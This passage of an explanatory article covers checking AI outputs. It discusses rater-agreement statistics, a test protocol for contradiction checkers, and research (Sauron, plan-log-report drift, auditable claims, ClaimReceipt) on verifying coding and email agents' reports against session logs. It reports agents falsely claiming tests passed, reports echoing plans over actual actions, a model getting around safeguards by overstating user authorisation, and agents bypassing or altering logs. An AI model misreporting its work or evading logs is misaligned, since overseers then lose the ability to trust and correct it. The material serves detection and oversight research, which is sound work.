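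But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that replacing κ with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the usual scale, which calls a κ above 0.8 "almost perfect", doesn't apply to AC1.

In *BanTMedQA*, the raters agreed that most pairs were good but almost never agreed on which ones were bad. The low κ reflects this disagreement, which the high AC1 doesn't reveal. Each rater rejected about 5% of the pairs, but based on the published figures, both rejected the same pair only about 0.2% of the time. Keeping only the pairs that both approved made the disagreement less harmful.

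Koomullil's three judges were unanimous 93.6% of the time, yet the lowest κ between any two of them was −0.014. The 93.6% matches 247 of the 264 accepted answers. If κ was calculated on the same 264, it couldn't have been above zero, because at most one judge dissented on each accepted answer, so no two judges rejected the same one. Dropping κ was reasonable, but unanimity is also weak evidence, because three judges that called everything contradicted would always be unanimous.

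Agreement scores are easier to interpret when the sample is balanced. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators 20 verdicts of each kind, so no label dominated, and the κ of 0.94 is informative. A builder checking a panel of judges can likewise mix in unaltered answers and harmless rewordings, which the judges should mark as not contradictory.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is for a checker that gives claims the four statuses and applies a release rule.

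1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the thresholds, the minimum support and the refutation limit on one set of answers, then test them on another. Publish the results for every setting tested, with the chosen one marked.

2. **Use clean, planted and natural sets.** In the planted set, vary the type of error and the length of the answer, and include some claims whose sources disagree. Reword some sound answers without changing their meaning, to find out whether the checker reacts to editing instead of contradictions. For the natural set, take answers from the system that readers will use and leave their errors alone.

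3. **Save the evidence with the answer.** Store each cited page as soon as the system produces the answer. If a page is unreadable, mark the affected claims "not checked" unless another page settles them.

4. **Keep the verifier out of the labelling.** People should label the claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and should search all the evidence, including passages the verifier ignored. If models help to select the test items, use different models from the one under test.

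5. **Label claims that the checker passed.** Checking only the flags can't reveal missed contradictions. With no misses, about 60 contradictions are enough to rule out a miss rate above 5%, and about 300 are enough for 1%. At a base rate of 4.1%, finding 60 natural cases means labelling about 1,460 randomly chosen claims, so most builders will need planted errors as well.

6. **Count refusals separately.** Blocking "Insufficient information" isn't a false block, and counting it as one distorted an early run of the HotpotQA experiment by 24 percentage points. But refusals still matter to readers. In the final run, the model declined 22 of the 225 unaltered cases and the checker blocked 13 more, so 35 readers (15.6%) would have received no answer. Empty replies need their own count too. Koomullil found that some models used up their output allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing,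 which a program can mistake for a verdict.

7. **Publish the full table of ratings.** Give the raw agreement and κ, and state how often the raters agreed on the rarer label. If nearly all the items have the same label, add a balanced sample before drawing conclusions from either statistic.

8. **Estimate how many flags will be right in use.** Recalculate this share with the base rate from the natural set. If there are too few natural errors to measure the base rate well, show the result for several plausible rates.

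9. **Report contradicted claims and silent evidence separately.** A combined figure can hide poor results on contradictions, as in this invented test of 110 claims without adequate support:

| Human label | Marked supported | Marked contradicted or contested | Marked unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted (40 claims) | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Not addressed by the evidence (70 claims) | 12 | 7 | 51 |

The checker recognised only 28 of the 40 contradictions (70%), although with two labels it would seem to catch 94 of the 110 claims (85%). It treated another eight contradictions as missing support, which a release rule may allow. It also wrongly reported contrary evidence for seven claims that the sources never mention.

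## Checking an agent's report against the record of what it did

When an agent edits files, runs programs or sends emails and then reports on its work, the evidence for the report is a record of the session. This record usually consists of a log of the agent's tool calls (the commands and other operations it requested) with their results, and the final state of the files and data.

Unlike an omission from a document, an omission from a log can refute a claim. If a complete log contains no command that runs tests, the claim "I ran the tests" is false. If the log might be missing entries, the lack of such a command doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The agent may also have written some of the evidence, so a file called "test results" may only repeat what the agent says in its report.

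### What a program can check directly

Suppose an agent updates the Aldwick Maritime Museum's website and reports, "The adult weekday price is now £9. All tests pass." The log has four entries:

1. Edit the ticket page.
2. Run all 42 tests: 41 pass and one fails.
3. Edit the ticket page again.
4. Run six of the tests: all six pass.

A program can compare the price on the final page with £9 and confirm that the agent ran tests after the last edit. But that run covered only six tests, so the log doesn't show that all 42 pass. It doesn't contradict the claim either, because the second edit may have fixed the one failure without breaking anything else. A verifier has to judge what "all tests" means and whether the output is enough to support the claim.

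Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, a system that combines both kinds of check. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of requirements, so a builder who wants to check a report would first turn each claim into a requirement. A language model searches the log and the final state in small portions and proposes statements of fact, each with the location of its source. A program retrieves the source and rejects the statement if it can't find it. The statement then goes through one of two checks:

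| Statement | How Sauron checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent called a certain tool, or never did | A program searches the log |
| One action came before another | A program compares their positions |
| A stored value is $20,000 | A program compares the values |
| A file exists and is a spreadsheet | A program reads the list of files |
| The agent called a tool with certain arguments | A model reads the log entry |
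| The report blames overspending on one-off purchases | A model reads the passage |

The model that makes these judgements receives only the statement and its source, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict on a requirement only if the verdict is based on statements that passed this check.

In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent said it had updated the report. The saved report gave $1,147 as the total spent at Amazon, but the account data in the log gave $1,832.48. A checker has to read both the log and the saved report to find this contradiction.

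### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded sessions and paired each session with a matching one that lacked the fault. The 637 pairs covered 13 kinds of fault, such as a claim about an action the agent never took. All the checkers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Checker | Faults caught | Sound sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
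| Gandalf, with the full log and final state | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, with only the request and final reply | 51% | 68% |

The last row shows that a checker can learn little from an agent's own account. Access to the log helps, but Gandalf and Autorubric still missed many conflicts between the log and the final state.

Sauron had an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 requirements that people graded in 100 unaltered sessions, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf. Finding the exact location of real errors was harder. On another set of logs, Sauron found an average of 73% of the places people marked as errors in general tasks, and 43% in software tasks.

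Replacing the program's checks with the model's judgement didn't measurably change accuracy, partly because few statements in that test were exact enough for a program to check. The program's checks still have an advantage, because persuasive wording can't affect a comparison of two numbers. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's text can mislead the model's checks.

If Sauron runs out of time or computing budget, it marks any undecided requirement as "unmet" and adds a note that evidence is missing. A contradiction checker should treat these cases as unknown.

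### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studies 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. It compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. To make the three comparable, it sorts the steps in each into six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists or other agents) and other.

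Their measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both lists in the same order, even if other steps come in between:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of steps in the plan

drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / number of steps in the report

Suppose the plan is read, write, execute, but the log contains read, write, read, write. The agent reports, "I updated the page and ran the tests", which is coded as write, execute. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so the divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the drift is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than the actual work.

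Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, and 39% had positive drift. Drift tended to rise with divergence (correlation 0.55). When agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. When the log contains the whole plan in order, every step the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so drift can't be positive. The positive drift at high divergence is better evidence because the formulas allow it but don't require it.

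The study also found that reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log, mostly because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

A checker that starts from the report can't notice an action the report leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as ones that delete a folder and everything in it. A checker could search the log for such commands and require the report to mention each one.

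### How often reports are false

Some of the reports were plainly unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after 12 actions, none of which ran a test. It had only searched the text of the test files. A check based only on the six action types can't detect this error, because searching files with a command and running tests both count as "execute".

A language model judged 35.3% of all the claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this figure. In a sample of 99 claims, a human coder found 63 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 35.3%, but the study can't establish it.

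Some developers also test how honestly their models report on work. In one Anthropic test, a model summarises a prewritten coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss. According to Digital Applied (2026), the company's June 2026 system card gives dishonest-summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The test measures how a model describes a session it was given, which may differ from how it reports its own work.

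Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the new model as less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it completed a task. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes worked around safeguards, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

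A model with a low rate of serious incidents can still make ordinary mistakes. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the June card, describes a review of 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

### Claims that the records can't settle

Even an honest and careful checker can't settle a claim if the necessary record doesn't exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a claim needs four things before anyone can check it: a stated policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

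Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented records from a firm whose agent sends emails. The firm says that a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, the researchers limit it to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026. A person must approve the recipient and the attachment in advance through a separate server. The agent logs its own actions, the server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm.

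The agent's log contains three emails. It is signed, and each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The log passes both checks. But the gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, and the server has no approval for the fourth. There are three possible explanations:

- The agent sent the email by a route that bypassed its log.
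- The log lost the entry.
- A person used the same account.

In the first two cases, the agent broke the policy if the server's log is complete. In the third, the policy doesn't apply to the email. The records are the same in every case, so any rule that gives a definite verdict will be wrong in at least one of them. The only sound verdict on this email is "undecidable". The claim "I sent three emails" would be undecidable for the same reason. A checker could settle both questions if the gateway recorded which program sent each email.

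"Undecidable" is narrower than the "unknown" status, which may only mean that the checker needs to search again. When a claim is undecidable, searching the same records again can't help, so Zhao and colleagues want the auditor to name the missing record.

One violation is enough to contradict a claim about every email. In the same case, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for another email, but the server had no approval for it. This contradicts the firm's claim for March, even though the fourth email stays undecidable. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor must rule out any violation that the records don't show. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never rule out such violations alone. If the agent leaves out a forbidden email, the log looks the same as if the email had never existed.

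Signatures protect only entries that somebody wrote, so they don't solve this problem. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. The fingerprint chain kept by the software running the agent flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

### Testing whether a record is sufficient and complete

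Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, distinguish sufficiency from coverage. A record is sufficient if it contains enough information to work out whether a claim is true. Coverage is about whether records exist for every run that was supposed to happen. Sufficiency works like Jiao and colleagues' test of admissibility for measurements. If two runs would leave the same record, the claim must have the same truth value in both. A record of only the sale price, for example, isn't sufficient for a claim about the seller's profit, which also depends on what the item cost.

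To check that a report covers every run, the operator signs a list of all the planned runs before the first one starts. If the list has eight test runs and an agent reports only the five that passed, the three missing results will be obvious.

Zhu and Chang tested the method on a simulated hotel market in which AI agents buy and sell. The claims were about the results of these experiments, not about agents' reports of their own work. The program reproduced every economic result in 1,392 past records. It replayed 600 transactions from start to finish because their sellers followed fixed scripts. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offer, since rerunning a language model might produce a different offer.

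The program also agreed with all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit, gave the expected result for 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes. These tests are small, and Zhu and Chang designed the faults themselves. A more useful finding is that a transcript with the final outcome was not enough to check any of the 12 claims they considered, because it left out details such as the buyer's private valuation and the rules for choosing an offer.

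The past records couldn't provide a real test of coverage because Zhu and Chang reconstructed the lists of planned runs afterwards. They therefore ran 30 new transactions from a list signed in advance:

| Evidence available | Coverage | Claims about profit and other economic results |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | Pass | The program could check them |
| One final record missing | Inconclusive | The program could not confirm that the accounts were complete |
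| Private data withheld | Pass | Inconclusive |

The extra records added only about 0.02% to the time the models took and needed 9.9 kilobytes per transaction. However, the signed list can't reveal a run that was never listed and bypassed the recording system. One operator held all the signing keys, so the test didn't show what would happen if an independent party held them.

### Who wrote the evidence

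Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. They classify links in a record by where they came from, which helps to place the methods above:

| Origin | Example | What a checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the software that runs the agent | The agent ran the test program | Confirm that the log is genuine and complete |
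| Inferred afterwards by a person or model | The test output supports "The bug is fixed" | Check the judgement against other evidence |
| Declared by the agent | "I chose this fix because the old price was wrong" | Look for evidence that the agent didn't write |

Sauron uses recorded events to make and check inferences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare what an agent says in its plan and its report with the record of what it did. ClaimReceipt and the method from Zhao and colleagues test whether the record is good enough to support a verdict.

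A log usually isn't enough to verify a claim about causes. An agent may report "My edit fixed the error" after a failed test, an edit and a successful test, but the error could have disappeared for another reason. A checker can run the test again without the edit. If the test still passes, the edit didn't fix the error.

Evidence can also be genuine but belong to a different claim. For example, an agent might cite yesterday's successful test run as proof that today's code works. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attaches each claim to its exact source passage, the version of the source and the log of the session that produced the claim. Its checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap these parts between claims or sessions.

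This method establishes where a claim came from but not whether the source supports it. In another test, Hu and colleagues wrote 16 claims designed to fool a simple word-matching check, and all 16 passed. The method also depends on trustworthy recording software, so an agent that can alter what the software records could still produce a valid receipt for a false claim.

Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs being protected against later changes. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from the original evidence to the agent's final action. Their selection of works isn't exhaustive, but these findings suggest that a builder can't assume an agent's log is suitable as evidence. At a minimum, the log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and a second system should record important actions such as payments and emails.
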